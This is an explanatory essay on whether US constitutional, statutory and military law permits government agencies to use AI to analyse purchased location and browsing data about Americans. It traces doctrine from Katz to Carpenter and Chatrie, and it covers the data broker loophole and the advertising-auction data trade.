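# Whether US law permits AI-driven mass surveillance of Americans

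## What counts as a search, and why the answer turns on it

AI-driven mass surveillance is the use of artificial intelligence to sort through large stores of personal data and draw conclusions about the people the data describes. In the United States, much of that data comes from ordinary businesses, and government agencies can buy it. Federal law has no single rule for the practice, and lawyers disagree about how far older rules apply to it. The disagreement became public in February 2026, when the Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic had a dispute over contract terms that barred the military from using Anthropic's model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans.

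Most of the legal problem appears in a simple case where an agency never asks a judge for approval. The agency pays a data broker, a company that collects personal data from phone apps and advertising systems and sells it, for a year of phone location records covering one city. Each record holds a device number, a time and a pair of coordinates. An analyst then asks a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, who attended a protest outside city hall. The model finds the phones that were near the building that afternoon, works out where each phone usually is at night, and matches those addresses to names in another file.

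In ordinary speech, the agency has put the protesters under surveillance, because the government now knows who was there. A constitutional lawyer would first ask whether the agency conducted a "search", the narrower term used in the Fourth Amendment. If it did, it normally needed a warrant. If it did not, the amendment's ban on unreasonable searches does not apply, however much the agency learned, and any limit has to come from somewhere else.

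The legal meaning of "search" also differs from the dictionary definition. Justice Neil Gorsuch quoted an 1828 dictionary that defines searching as looking something over or through to find something. He was writing only for himself in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court decision on location records that police compel a company to hand over. The analyst's question easily fits the dictionary definition, but Gorsuch would first ask whether the records were the protester's own "papers" or "effects". The majority applied a different test, which dates from 1967.

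### The warrant rule and the expectation of privacy

The Fourth Amendment protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. The majority in *Chatrie* restated the rule that when officers are looking for evidence of a crime, a search is generally reasonable only if a neutral magistrate approved it beforehand. The magistrate must find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the place to be searched contains evidence. The warrant must also describe the search with enough particularity to prevent general rummaging. Emergencies are the best-known exception to the warrant requirement.

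The particularity requirement makes the rule difficult to apply to bulk data, because it is hard to imagine a warrant that properly described a year of everybody's movements in a city. If the purchase in the protest example is a search, the agency probably could not get a warrant for all of that data and would have to ask for much less.

Until the 1960s the Supreme Court generally found a search only where the government had physically trespassed on someone's property. In *Katz v. US* (1967), FBI agents suspected Charles Katz of phoning betting information from Los Angeles to Miami and Boston, and had attached a recording device to the outside of the public phone booth he used. The government argued that this was not a search because the agents never entered the booth. The Court disagreed, reasoning that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places" and that a caller who shuts the door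 and pays the toll may assume he is not speaking to the world. It accepted that the agents had acted with restraint and that a judge could have authorised exactly what they did, but it reversed the conviction because they had no warrant.

Justice John Marshall Harlan's concurring opinion in *Katz* supplied the test that courts still use. A person must have shown an actual expectation of privacy, and society must be prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable. A trespass on protected property can still count as a search, but most arguments about data depend on Harlan's test. The majority opinion also said that the Fourth Amendment does not protect what a person knowingly exposes to the public, a limit the Court relied on nine years later.

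### Records in someone else's hands

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a depositor had no Fourth Amendment interest in his bank records. Treasury agents investigating an untaxed whiskey distillery in Georgia had served subpoenas on two banks for the records of a suspect, Mitch Miller. A subpoena is a demand for records that requires no finding of probable cause, and a court clerk had issued these forms blank for the prosecutor's office to complete. The banks let the agents see the records and did not tell Miller. The Court reasoned that the records belonged to the banks, that Miller had given them the information voluntarily, and that a depositor "takes the risk" that a bank will pass the information on, even if he assumed the bank would use it only for a limited purpose.

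The telephone case, *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), began when a woman in Baltimore received threatening calls from a man who said he had robbed her. Without a warrant, the police had the phone company attach a pen register to the line of a suspect, Michael Lee Smith. The device recorded the numbers he dialled but not what he said, and it showed a call to the victim. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this was not a search. It reasoned that callers know they must give the number to the company to be connected, so they assume the risk that the company will give it to the police. Together, the two cases form the basis of the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a business.

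Under the broadest reading that the language of *Miller* and *Smith* allows, the agency in the protest example has not searched anyone. The protesters gave their locations to apps, the apps passed them to a broker, and the broker sold them to the agency.

Yet the opinions themselves give some reason for caution. In a footnote to his majority opinion in *Miller*, Justice Lewis Powell said the case did not involve a wide-ranging inquiry into intimate matters through "unreviewed executive discretion". He pointed out that the agents in Georgia had used narrow subpoenas that were subject to legal restraints. An agency that buys records of a whole city's movements uses no subpoena and names no suspect, which is close to what Powell described. His footnote left open how the Court would rule on such a case. The reasoning in *Smith* likewise relied on how little a pen register could reveal, since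 the device did not even show whether anyone had picked up the phone.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in *Smith*, argued that people assume a risk only if they have a choice, and that someone who cannot practically do without a telephone has none. He also thought the assumption-of-risk argument was circular, because if privacy depends on the risks people know about, the government could shrink it by announcing that it will open a sample of the mail. Marshall thought courts should ask what risks a person "should be forced to assume in a free and open society".

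His first point has since gained support. The Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) and again in *Chatrie*, partly because people do not share such records in any meaningful sense. Both cases, however, concerned records that police had compelled a company to produce. Federal agencies maintain that the warrant requirement does not cover records they buy, according to *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, a Just Security essay on the Pentagon's use of AI. Critics call this gap the data broker loophole.

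Jake Laperruque, a surveillance specialist at the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, wrote in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (2026) that the executive branch had never publicly explained how its purchases satisfy the Fourth Amendment, despite years of questions from Congress. As of March 2026, no independent court had ruled on the purchases.

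### How data arrives without a warrant

Subpoenas like those in *Miller* name an account holder, but purchases of data do not. Buying data is one of three main ways agencies get Americans' data in bulk without a warrant for any individual. A second is reading what people post in public. The agency's legal position is strongest here because a public post is the clearest example of something a person knowingly exposes.

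The remaining route is foreign intelligence. An agency targets foreigners abroad and also collects their conversations with Americans, which lawyers call incidental collection. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed such targeting without individual warrants until it lapsed in June 2026. Laperruque estimated that surveillance under Section 702 collected the communications of thousands, and potentially millions, of Americans. Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, governs intelligence work that no statute regulates.

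Purchase and incidental collection overlap. Military and intelligence agencies also buy commercial datasets under Executive Order 12333, and they treat the Americans in those datasets as incidental to a foreign purpose. As Laperruque observed, an agency can expect to receive a great many Americans' records while saying that it did not set out to collect them.

### Acquiring, keeping and analysing

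Law and policy treat acquiring, keeping and analysing data as separate acts. Fourth Amendment cases have mostly been about acquisition. Katz objected to the recording and Miller to the subpoenas, and in each case the Court asked whether the government needed a judge's permission to get the information.

The agencies largely set their own rules for keeping data. A 2024 policy framework for the intelligence agencies on commercially available information, meaning data that anyone can buy, lists possible controls such as restricting access to a dataset, requiring a written justification for using it, or deleting Americans' details from it. Just Security noted that each agency decides which of these controls it needs. Retention matters because it lets an analyst ask questions that nobody had in mind when the agency bought the data. The agency in the example might buy its records in January and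 not hear of the protest until June.

Ordinary speech and official usage differ most over whether analyzing data counts as surveillance. The government has long maintained, as Laperruque explained, that "surveillance" refers to collecting data and not to using it afterwards. When the FBI, the CIA or the National Security Agency looks up an American in a database of communications it already holds, the government does not count the lookup as surveillance. It has defended warrantless foreign intelligence programs on that basis for more than a decade. In the protest example, this definition oddly omits the question to the model, even though that step singled out the protesters and the purchase, which took in everyone, did not.

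A respectable argument for dividing things this way is that police officers and judges need to know at the outset whether an act requires a warrant. The majority in *Chatrie* repeated a line from 1948 that a search "is good or bad when it starts", meaning that police cannot justify a search by pointing to what they found. The principle also makes it awkward to say that a lawful purchase became unlawful months later because a computer found a pattern in what was bought. Supporters of the mosaic theory answer that combining many harmless facts about a person can itself be a search, even if gathering each of them was not. In their view, the search in the example started when the analyst typed the question. That avoids the hindsight problem, but it leaves courts to decide how much combining amounts to a search.

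### Where limits come from

If the Fourth Amendment does not restrain the agency, three other kinds of rules might. They differ considerably in how easy they are to remove and in who can challenge a violation.

| Source of the limit | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | The Supreme Court, by reinterpreting it; Congress and the states, by amendment | Courts, when a defendant or another affected person brings a claim |
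| Statute | Congress with the president, or Congress alone over a veto | Courts, where the law gives someone a claim; prosecutors, where a breach is a crime; Congress, through oversight and funding |
| Executive order or agency policy | The president or the agency | Mainly officials inside the executive branch |
| Contract | The agency and the company, by agreement | The agency or the company |

Constitutional limits are the hardest to remove, but courts enforce them only when someone brings a challenge, usually a criminal defendant who asks a judge to exclude evidence. Even a defendant who proves a violation may lose, because evidence is generally admissible if officers relied in good faith on a warrant. An agency that lists protesters and prosecutes none of them may never face such a challenge, and the protesters may never learn of the list. The Court in *Miller* called the banks' failure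 to notify their customer "unattractive" but attached no legal consequence to it.

Congress can act without waiting for a court case. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Chatrie*, argued that the Court had long recognised legislatures as primarily responsible for regulating new investigative methods. His argument is stronger if legislatures do regulate them. *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute critical of the Pentagon's approach, found that Congress had done very little about military AI.

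Presidents have filled some of the gaps in the law with rules that their successors can rescind. A 2024 memorandum from President Biden required agencies to test national security AI for privacy risks, but let them waive its safeguards, for instance where these would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", as the Brennan Center noted. President Trump rescinded it on June 5, 2026. According to Just Security, the replacement requires AI use to respect civil liberties and privacy law but does not specify how. Private citizens can seldom sue when agencies breach such documents. Executive Order 12333, for example, says it is not intended to create rights that a person could enforce.

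Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI, thinks worry about a policy vacuum is overdone. He told Axios, for *AI's mass surveillance problem*, that the department already had sufficient policy on AI and autonomous weapons. He may be right, but the department can rewrite its own policy. A contract gives an outside company a say, since it can refuse to sell on terms it dislikes, but gives no say to the people whose data is involved. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, told Axios that a democracy should not be content to let either the Pentagon or a company decide such matters.

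Drafting a limit is harder still because US law has no general definition of "mass surveillance". The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act defines "electronic surveillance", a narrower term. Laperruque pointed out that the main surveillance authorities generally don't define "tracking" or "monitoring". The Pentagon's chief technology officer could therefore maintain that law and policy already forbid mass surveillance of Americans while the department kept buying their data in bulk, because the department does not count those purchases as mass surveillance. Just Security would instead judge by how much information about Americans the government collects and analyses, regardless of how it obtained it.

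## The law before AI: statutes, military rules and Carpenter, 1974 to 2018

Congress passed several of the laws that bear on the protest example after learning that the Army had spent years doing something similar by hand. None of those laws mentions artificial intelligence. Most of them regulate a particular way of getting information, such as a wiretap or a demand to a phone company, so they may not apply to an agency that gets the same information another way.

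### The Army's files on civilians

In 1970 Christopher Pyle, a former captain in Army intelligence, disclosed in two magazine articles that the Army was collecting intelligence on purely domestic politics and storing it on computers. The Harvard Crimson's *The Surveillance Scene Everyone Must Know* (1970) summarised the articles. The operation, which the Army called CONUS, short for continental United States, began in 1965 and grew quickly after the riots of summer 1967.

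CONUS Intel, as the program became known, had some 1,500 agents, who monitored and infiltrated civil rights organisations, anti-war demonstrations and women's liberation groups, according to Just Security. Estimates of how many people the Army kept files on differ widely. The Crimson's article mentioned files on millions of Americans. The Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate in 1975 and 1976, estimated that the Army created files on 100,000 people between the mid-1960s and 1971, according to a passage reproduced by Alpha History. The committee's figure is probably more reliable, because the committee had access to official records that Pyle lacked.

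In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court voted five to four to reject a suit by activists who said the Army's surveillance discouraged them from speaking freely. The majority held that feeling discouraged was not enough and that the activists had to show some specific harm. The Court did not decide whether the Army could lawfully keep its surveillance files.

A Senate subcommittee then considered S. 2318, a bill to restrict military surveillance of civilians, and held hearings on April 9 and 10, 1974. Lawrence Baskir, in *Reflections on the Senate Investigation of Army Surveillance*, quoted an objection that the bill lumped together "all kinds of innocent information" and might infringe the military's First Amendment rights. The bill never became law, so the limits on military files about civilians come mainly from general privacy statutes and from rules that the executive branch wrote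 for itself.

### The Privacy Act of 1974

The Privacy Act, which Congress passed in December 1974, governs the records that federal agencies keep about citizens and permanent residents. One clause, which seems to fit the Army's files, forbids an agency to maintain any record "describing how any individual exercises rights guaranteed by the First Amendment". The act defines "maintain" to include collecting, using and disseminating. Joining a peaceful protest is an exercise of those rights, so the clause covers a list of the people who attended one.

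The clause applies more clearly to the agency's analysis than to its purchase. A "record" under the act must contain a name or another identifier assigned to an individual. The broker's file holds only device numbers, and lawyers could argue about whether those count as identifiers. The model produces a list of names, which plainly meets the requirement. This emphasis on analysis is roughly the reverse of the Fourth Amendment's focus on acquisition.

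However, an agency may keep such a record if a statute expressly authorises it, if the individual agrees, or if the record is "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity". An agency investigating a broken window at city hall could plausibly claim the list under the law enforcement exception. Courts disagree about how long an agency may keep a record under that exception. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled in 1996 that an agency may keep a record if it had a proper law enforcement reason to collect it. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, ruled in 2019 that the reason must still exist for the agency to keep the record. The editor of an anti-war website had brought that case against the FBI.

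Other parts of the act are looser still. An agency generally needs a person's written consent to disclose a record, with a dozen exceptions. The broadest allows any "routine use" that the agency has announced publicly and that is compatible with its purpose in collecting the record. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies may also exempt many files from people's right to see their own records, although they cannot exempt themselves from the First Amendment clause. A protester on the list would therefore have trouble finding out, and could win damages only by proving that the violation was intentional or willful and, since a 2012 Supreme Court decision, that it caused a financial loss. Hannah Bloch-Wehba (2026), in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, called for broader coverage and independent oversight.

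### The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978

The Church Committee also found that the National Security Agency (NSA) had obtained millions of private telegrams between 1947 and 1975 under a secret arrangement with three telegraph companies. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1972 that the government needs a warrant to wiretap domestic groups for national security, but it did not decide what the Constitution requires when the target is a foreign power or its agent.

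Congress answered much of that question in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA. The act created a special court that meets in secret. To conduct "electronic surveillance" for intelligence purposes inside the United States, the government generally has to show that court probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. The government may not treat an American as a foreign agent solely because of activities that the First Amendment protects. Officials who conduct electronic surveillance without legal authority commit a crime, and the victims can sue.

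These protections depend on the definition of electronic surveillance, which has four parts. Three cover the contents of phone calls and other communications in different circumstances. The fourth covers other uses of a device in the United States to monitor a person, such as with a hidden microphone. Every part requires "an electronic, mechanical, or other surveillance device", and three of the four apply only where a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy and the police would need a warrant.

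Buying a file from a broker does not fit this definition well. The agency installs no device, and the broker's apps collected the locations for business reasons before the agency was involved. Even if a phone that reports its owner's position every few minutes counts as a surveillance device, as a critic could argue, the critic would still have to show that the police would need a warrant for the same information, which is again the constitutional question. FISA therefore offers little independent protection against purchases. Congress later added other powers to the act, including Section 702 in 2008.

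### Why a phone company may not hand over records and a data broker may

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is more relevant to AI-driven surveillance because it regulates companies that hold other people's data. It is chapter 121 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*. Section 2702, the important provision, limits what a company may disclose voluntarily.

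Section 2702 bars a company that provides a communication service to the public from knowingly divulging the contents of stored messages to "any person or entity". Its ban on divulging customer records, which include the numbers a person called and the cell towers their phone used, covers only disclosure "to any governmental entity". Exceptions allow disclosure with the customer's consent, for instance, or where the company needs to protect its own rights or property.

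If an agency offers to buy a year of customers' location records from a phone company, the company must refuse. The government must instead compel disclosure through the warrants, court orders and subpoenas set out in section 2703. This restriction does not cover a data broker making the same offer, because the broker is not a governmental entity. An exception in section 2702 expressly permits disclosure of customer records to what PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2702* summarises as "non‑governmental persons".

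Once the broker has the records, it can usually sell them to the agency, because the ban applies to companies that provide communication services, or computer storage and processing, to the public. A firm that only buys and sells data provides neither, and the people in its files are not its customers. The table shows how the act treats each transfer when there is no consent, emergency or legal order.

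| Transfer | Contents of messages | Customer records |
|---|---|---|
| Phone company to government agency | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Phone company to data broker | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Data broker to government agency | Generally not covered | Generally not covered |

The act often does not apply even to the company that first collects the data. A weather app that records a phone's position may not provide a communication service, in which case its developer can sell the data to anyone, including the government, without breaching section 2702. Section 222 of the Communications Act also generally requires phone companies to get a customer's approval before disclosing location information for purposes unrelated to the service.

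Elizabeth Goitein (2022), a surveillance law specialist at the Brennan Center, told a House committee that the government was exploiting gaps of this kind to collect data that the Fourth Amendment protects "without any legal process whatsoever". The defence is that Congress wrote the gap into the text. It protected message contents from everyone and customer records only from the government, so it evidently understood the difference. A court that reads statutes literally would find it hard to extend the statute to brokers. It might have more room to apply the statute if a broker bought records on an agency's instructions from a phone company that knew where they were going, because the company would then arguably be "knowingly" divulging them to the government. The statute is much harder to apply to ordinary brokers, who collect records first and look for customers afterwards.

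### The military's own limits

Three further limits apply specifically to the military or intelligence agencies. The oldest is the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which makes it a crime to use the armed forces to "execute the laws" unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The penalty is up to two years in prison. The best-known exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president use troops to suppress rebellion and, in some circumstances, to enforce federal law.

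The act mostly concerns soldiers doing police work, such as making arrests or searching houses. It does not forbid the military to gather information for its own purposes, and a 1981 statute lets the armed forces give civilian police relevant information collected in the normal course of training or operations. If military analysts picked out the protesters at the request of a police force that wanted to arrest them, there would be a serious argument that the analysts had broken the law. If they did it to assess threats to a nearby base, the act would probably not apply.

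President Reagan's Executive Order 12333 lets intelligence agencies collect information about US persons, mainly citizens and permanent residents, only in certain categories and under procedures the attorney general has approved. Inside the country, agencies must use the least intrusive collection techniques feasible. They may not collect foreign intelligence "for the purpose of acquiring information concerning the domestic activities of United States persons". The protest was a domestic activity, so an agency that bought the data to identify protesters would have difficulty calling it foreign intelligence.

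The order's first category of permitted information, however, is "publicly available" information. The order also requires the attorney general to find probable cause that a target is a foreign power or its agent before an intelligence agency uses any technique for which the police would need a warrant. Whether that safeguard applies to purchased location data again depends on whether the purchase is a search.

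Defense Department Manual 5240.01, issued in August 2016, contains the detailed procedures for the Pentagon's intelligence agencies. It defines publicly available information to include anything "available to the public by subscription or purchase", as well as information that is published, broadcast or accessible online. A commercial database of phone movements therefore falls into the same category as a newspaper article, even though the people in the database never published anything.

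Critics do have one argument based on the wording. A product must be available "to the public", and some brokers sell only to approved companies or government agencies. It would be odd to call a dataset public if an ordinary person could not buy it. The manual does not specify how many customers a product must be available to, and the agencies are the first to interpret it.

Some restrictions apply even to data classed as publicly available. Analysts need an authorised intelligence mission, and they may not collect information on Americans solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects. When a collection is likely to bring in a large amount of sensitive information about Americans, a senior official must decide whether to approve it and whether to add safeguards. The manual also limits how long an agency may keep Americans' information while deciding whether it needs it, generally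 to five years if the agency collected the information intentionally. These limits are useful, but the officials who apply them work for the department that wants the data.

The manual also changed when the rules begin to apply. The Intercept (2014), citing an internal handbook obtained by the American Civil Liberties Union, reported that the previous version treated information as "collected" only once an employee had received it for use in official duties and taken some further step. The handbook contrasted this with the Army's dictionary, which defined collection simply as gathering. Under the 2016 definition, information is collected when a defense intelligence component receives it, according to an account published by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. The new definition is stricter because a database that an agency buys and stores now counts as collected even if no one has read it.

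Looking at information without saving it still does not count as collection. The U.S. Army's *Army Directive 2025-15 (Use of Publicly Available Information for Intelligence Activities)* (2025) calls this "research", and says that collection begins when personnel copy, save, supplement or use what they have found. An analyst reading a protester's public posts moves from research to collection by pasting them into a report. Using an AI model to summarise the posts would seem to count as collection too, since the model copies and uses them.

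### Phone records under Section 215

The most direct precedent for bulk collection came from Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which was passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Section 215 let the government ask the FISA court for an order to produce "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was using the provision to obtain records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed the numbers at both ends of each call and when it took place, but not what people said.

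The government's two main arguments were that collecting dialled numbers was not a search under *Smith v. Maryland*, and that the whole collection was "relevant" because analysts needed everyone's records to find a terrorist's contacts. Officials stressed that, however large the database was, an analyst could search it only by starting with a number reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism.

In May 2015, a federal appeals court in New York rejected the second argument, holding that "relevant" could not stretch to cover practically every call in the country. It therefore did not need to decide the constitutional question. Meanwhile, the debate had changed how officials and politicians thought about metadata, which is information about a communication other than its contents. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, said that "we kill people based on metadata", which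 Just Security took as a reference to drone strikes.

Congress ended the program with the USA FREEDOM Act in June 2015. The act required the government to base each request on a "specific selection term", such as a person, an account or a device, that limited what it received as far as reasonably practicable. For business records orders, a broad area such as a city, a state or a zip code could not serve as the term on its own. The NSA could still ask phone companies for the records of particular numbers and their contacts, but it abandoned that smaller program too in 2019.

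If the agency in the protest example had asked the FISA court for a year of location records covering one city, this rule would have required the court to refuse. But the ban covers only three ways of obtaining records: orders for business records under FISA, FISA orders for devices that log calls and similar data, and national security letters, which are demands the FBI can issue without a judge. Jeramie Scott, who directs surveillance oversight at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argued in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (2026) that buying data undermines the ban. The argument is strong on what Congress was trying to achieve in 2015 but weaker on what the act forbids, since none of its provisions mentions purchases.

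### Jones and the mosaic theory

While Congress dealt with bulk records, the Supreme Court reconsidered how much a person's movements reveal. *United States v. Jones* (2012) concerned Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner in Washington, D.C., whom police suspected of dealing cocaine. Agents obtained a warrant to put a GPS tracker on his wife's Jeep, which he drove. They attached it a day after the deadline and in Maryland, where the warrant did not apply, so the government had to argue that it needed no warrant. The tracker recorded the Jeep's position to within 50 to 100 feet for 28 days and sent back more than 2,000 pages of data. A jury convicted Jones, and the judge sentenced him to life in prison.

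The appeals court used the mosaic theory to overturn Jones's conviction. It held that a stranger might see one of Jones's journeys, but nobody would see all the journeys he made in a month. The court borrowed the idea of a mosaic from the government, which had often argued that it must keep harmless-looking documents secret because an enemy could piece them together.

All nine justices agreed that the police had conducted a search, but disagreed about why. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion relied on the physical act of attaching the tracker to the Jeep. It held that the 1967 expectation-of-privacy test had added to the older trespass test without replacing it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still lists both tests. The trespass test does not help the protesters, because the agency never touched their phones.

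Justice Alito, writing for four justices, thought the majority had focused on a minor fact. He pointed out that its theory would not protect drivers if the government persuaded carmakers to build a tracker into every vehicle. He focused instead on how long the tracking lasted. In his view, short-term tracking was acceptable, but in most investigations "longer term GPS monitoring" intruded on reasonable expectations of privacy. He declined to say exactly when the monitoring of Jones became a search, only that it did so before four weeks had passed.

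Alito's main reason was practical. Before computers, he wrote, following someone for a month would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft. The police would have done it only in unusually important cases, so people were entitled to assume it would not happen to them. GPS removed that protection by making long-term tracking cheap. The same reasoning applies to software that can analyze a city's location records, although Alito thought legislation might be the best answer to such changes.

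Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined the majority but also agreed with Alito about long-term tracking, so five justices supported that view. She went further than Alito, worrying that the government could keep the records and "efficiently mine them for information years into the future" and suggesting that the Court might need to reconsider the third-party doctrine. She doubted that Americans would accept the government obtaining, without a warrant, a list of every website they had visited in the past week, month or year.

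Scalia's objections to Alito's approach remain the best case against the mosaic theory. If four weeks was too long, he asked, what about two days of tracking a man suspected of selling stolen electronics, or six months of tracking a suspected terrorist? He also objected that no earlier case had made the existence of a search depend on the seriousness of the crime. Alito answered that police who were unsure could always get a warrant. That is reasonable advice for an investigation of one suspect, but less helpful for a database covering a whole city, which no warrant could easily describe.

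### Carpenter v. United States

Six years later, the Court had to face the problem in a case that involved no trespass. Police had arrested four men suspected of armed robberies at Radio Shack and T-Mobile stores in and around Detroit. One of them confessed, named 15 accomplices and gave the FBI some of their phone numbers. Prosecutors then asked for the phone records of several suspects, including Timothy Carpenter.

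Prosecutors used section 2703(d) of the Stored Communications Act, which required "reasonable grounds to believe" that the records were relevant to an investigation, a standard well below probable cause. Judges issued two orders for Carpenter's records. The first was for 152 days of location records from MetroPCS, which produced 127 days. The second was for seven days from Sprint, which produced two days, from a period when his phone was roaming in Ohio. The government received 12,898 location points in total, an average of 101 a day, according to the UNC School of Government's *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a summary of the case.

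The records came from cell towers. Each time a phone connects to the network, the phone company logs the time and the tower, and often the section of the tower's coverage area. Sabrina McCubbin (2018), in *Summary*, explained that a phone can connect without the user doing anything, such as when a text message arrives. An FBI agent used the logs to place Carpenter's phone within two miles of four of the robberies. The jury convicted him on all but one count, and the appeals court upheld the convictions because the logs were the phone companies' business records.

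The Supreme Court reversed that decision five to four. Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Justices Ginsburg, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan, held that the government had conducted a search and generally needed a warrant. He described the case as lying between two lines of precedent. One concerned tracking people's movements and ended with *Jones*. The other was the third-party doctrine of *Miller* and *Smith*.

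On the first, Roberts relied heavily on the *Jones* concurrences. He thought phone records were more intrusive than a tracker on a car, because people leave their cars but carry their phones almost everywhere. The records also let the police look backwards, because phone companies kept them on everybody for up to five years, whereas the police must already suspect someone to use a GPS tracker. Whoever became a suspect had in effect "been tailed every moment of every day for five years", as McCubbin quoted the opinion. Carpenter's records were less precise than GPS, but Roberts answered that the technology was improving quickly and that the Court should take account of systems already in development.

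He then gave two reasons for not applying the third-party doctrine. First, a list of dialled numbers or cancelled cheques reveals a limited amount, while a log of someone's movements over months can reveal their family life, politics and religion. Second, Carpenter had not really volunteered the information, because a phone is practically indispensable in modern life and creates location records whenever it is switched on.

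The four dissenters each wrote separately. Justice Anthony Kennedy argued that the records belonged to the phone companies, which created them and decided how long to keep them, so Carpenter had no more claim to them than Miller had to his bank's files. He found it illogical to protect tower records but not credit card records, which can be just as revealing. He also disputed how revealing these tower records were, since they placed a phone only within an area of between about a dozen and several hundred city blocks. He added that phone companies already sold location data in a market worth billions of dollars, which he thought showed that customers could not reasonably expect the data to stay private. A supporter of the majority could answer that most customers did not know the market existed.

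Although Carpenter won at the Supreme Court, the appeals court upheld his convictions again in 2019 because the FBI had relied in good faith on the law as it then stood.

### What Carpenter left open

Roberts called the decision "a narrow one". In a footnote he said that accessing seven days of records was a search, apparently taking the figure from the order to Sprint, and declined to say whether a shorter period might escape Fourth Amendment scrutiny. The Court returned to the question of short periods in *Chatrie* in 2026. Roberts also expressed no view on "tower dumps", in which the police obtain a list of every device that connected to a particular tower during a certain time. The agency wants nearly the same information about the protest.

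The ruling left *Miller* and *Smith* in force for other kinds of record, and lower courts were cautious about extending it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, cited a 2019 survey of the early cases by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. In those cases, judges had found that *Carpenter* did not apply to fixed video cameras, online shopping histories or even bank records that revealed a person's location. It was unclear whether *Carpenter* protected browsing records, which can reveal as much about a person's beliefs as their movements do. Most people cannot avoid creating browsing records, which favours protection, but the holding covered only records of physical movement.

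The Court also said that it was not considering "other collection techniques involving foreign affairs or national security", as the UNC School of Government quoted it. This matters a good deal to the Pentagon, whose intelligence agencies can say that their work falls into that category. But the Court left open whether its reasoning applies to national security agencies, so a court could still apply it to them.

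*Carpenter* also did not address what happens when a company sells the records willingly. Government lawyers can point out that the opinion requires a warrant before "compelling" a phone company to hand over a customer's records, and that buying records involves no compulsion. Their opponents can cite the holding that a person keeps an expectation of privacy in "the record of his physical movements", whether the government uses its own technology or "leverages the technology of a wireless carrier". They can add that the police in *Jones* had not compelled anyone either, though *Jones* did involve a trespass. Kennedy's dissent partly supports each side. If he was right that the records belong to the company, the company can sell them. Yet he also defended the orders against Carpenter on the ground that a judge had reviewed them, and no judge reviews an agency's purchase of records.

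## Agencies buy location and browsing data, from 2018

The Supreme Court decided *Carpenter* in June 2018. Over roughly the next two and a half years, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the Pentagon with military intelligence, gave its staff permission five times to search purchased location data from phones in the United States. It did this without warrants because it believed it didn't need them. The public knows this because the agency told a senator. Most other evidence about government purchases has come from letters to Congress, leaked files and contract notices. The record is patchy, especially on browsing data, but it shows fairly well how the trade works and how agencies justify it.

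### From a weather app to a government contract

The records in the protest example probably came from an ordinary app. Suppose one of the protesters lets a weather app see her location. *Targeted Advertising Gives Your Location to the Government* (2026), an article by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), describes two ways her coordinates can reach a data broker.

The simpler way is through a software development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made code that developers build into their apps. Some brokers have their own SDKs and pay developers to include them. Once the protester lets the app see her location, the SDK can send it directly to the broker.

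The other way is through the auction that decides which advertisement she sees, known as real-time bidding. It takes milliseconds and works like this:

1. The app has an advertising space to fill and asks an advertising technology company for help.
2. That company assembles a "bid request", which may include the phone's advertising identifier, its GPS coordinates, its internet address, the name of the app and guesses about the user's interests.
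3. Thousands of potential advertisers, or firms acting for them, receive the request.
4. They compare it with any profile they already hold and decide whether to bid.
5. The highest bidder shows its advertisement, but every firm that received the request can keep the data.

A broker can therefore collect data from the weather app's users without any relationship with its developer, by taking part in the auctions, even if it never wins one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, found that the broker Mobilewalla had collected data on more than a billion people, an estimated 60 percent of it from these auctions. Leaked data from another broker, Gravy Analytics, referred to thousands of apps, including Tinder, Candy Crush and some pregnancy trackers. Several of the apps' developers said they had never heard of the company.

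The data often changes hands again before an agency gets it. Senator Ron Wyden (2024), an Oregon Democrat who has investigated the trade for years, wrote to the director of national intelligence that app developers sell to brokers, who sell to defence contractors, who sell to the government. The protester knowingly dealt only with the weather app. The last company may deliver a bulk file, as in the example, or keep the data on its own computers and sell the agency a search tool.

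### Why removing the name does not hide the person

Brokers can link these records without names by using the advertising identifier, a code that Apple and Google assign to each phone. Phones have had these codes since 2012. If a weather app reports a code at eight in the morning and a game reports the same code at midnight, the broker knows that both records came from the same phone.

The phone's movements then narrow down who owns it. The owner probably lives where the phone is at night and works where it is on weekdays, and few people share both addresses. Property records or a staff directory may supply the name.

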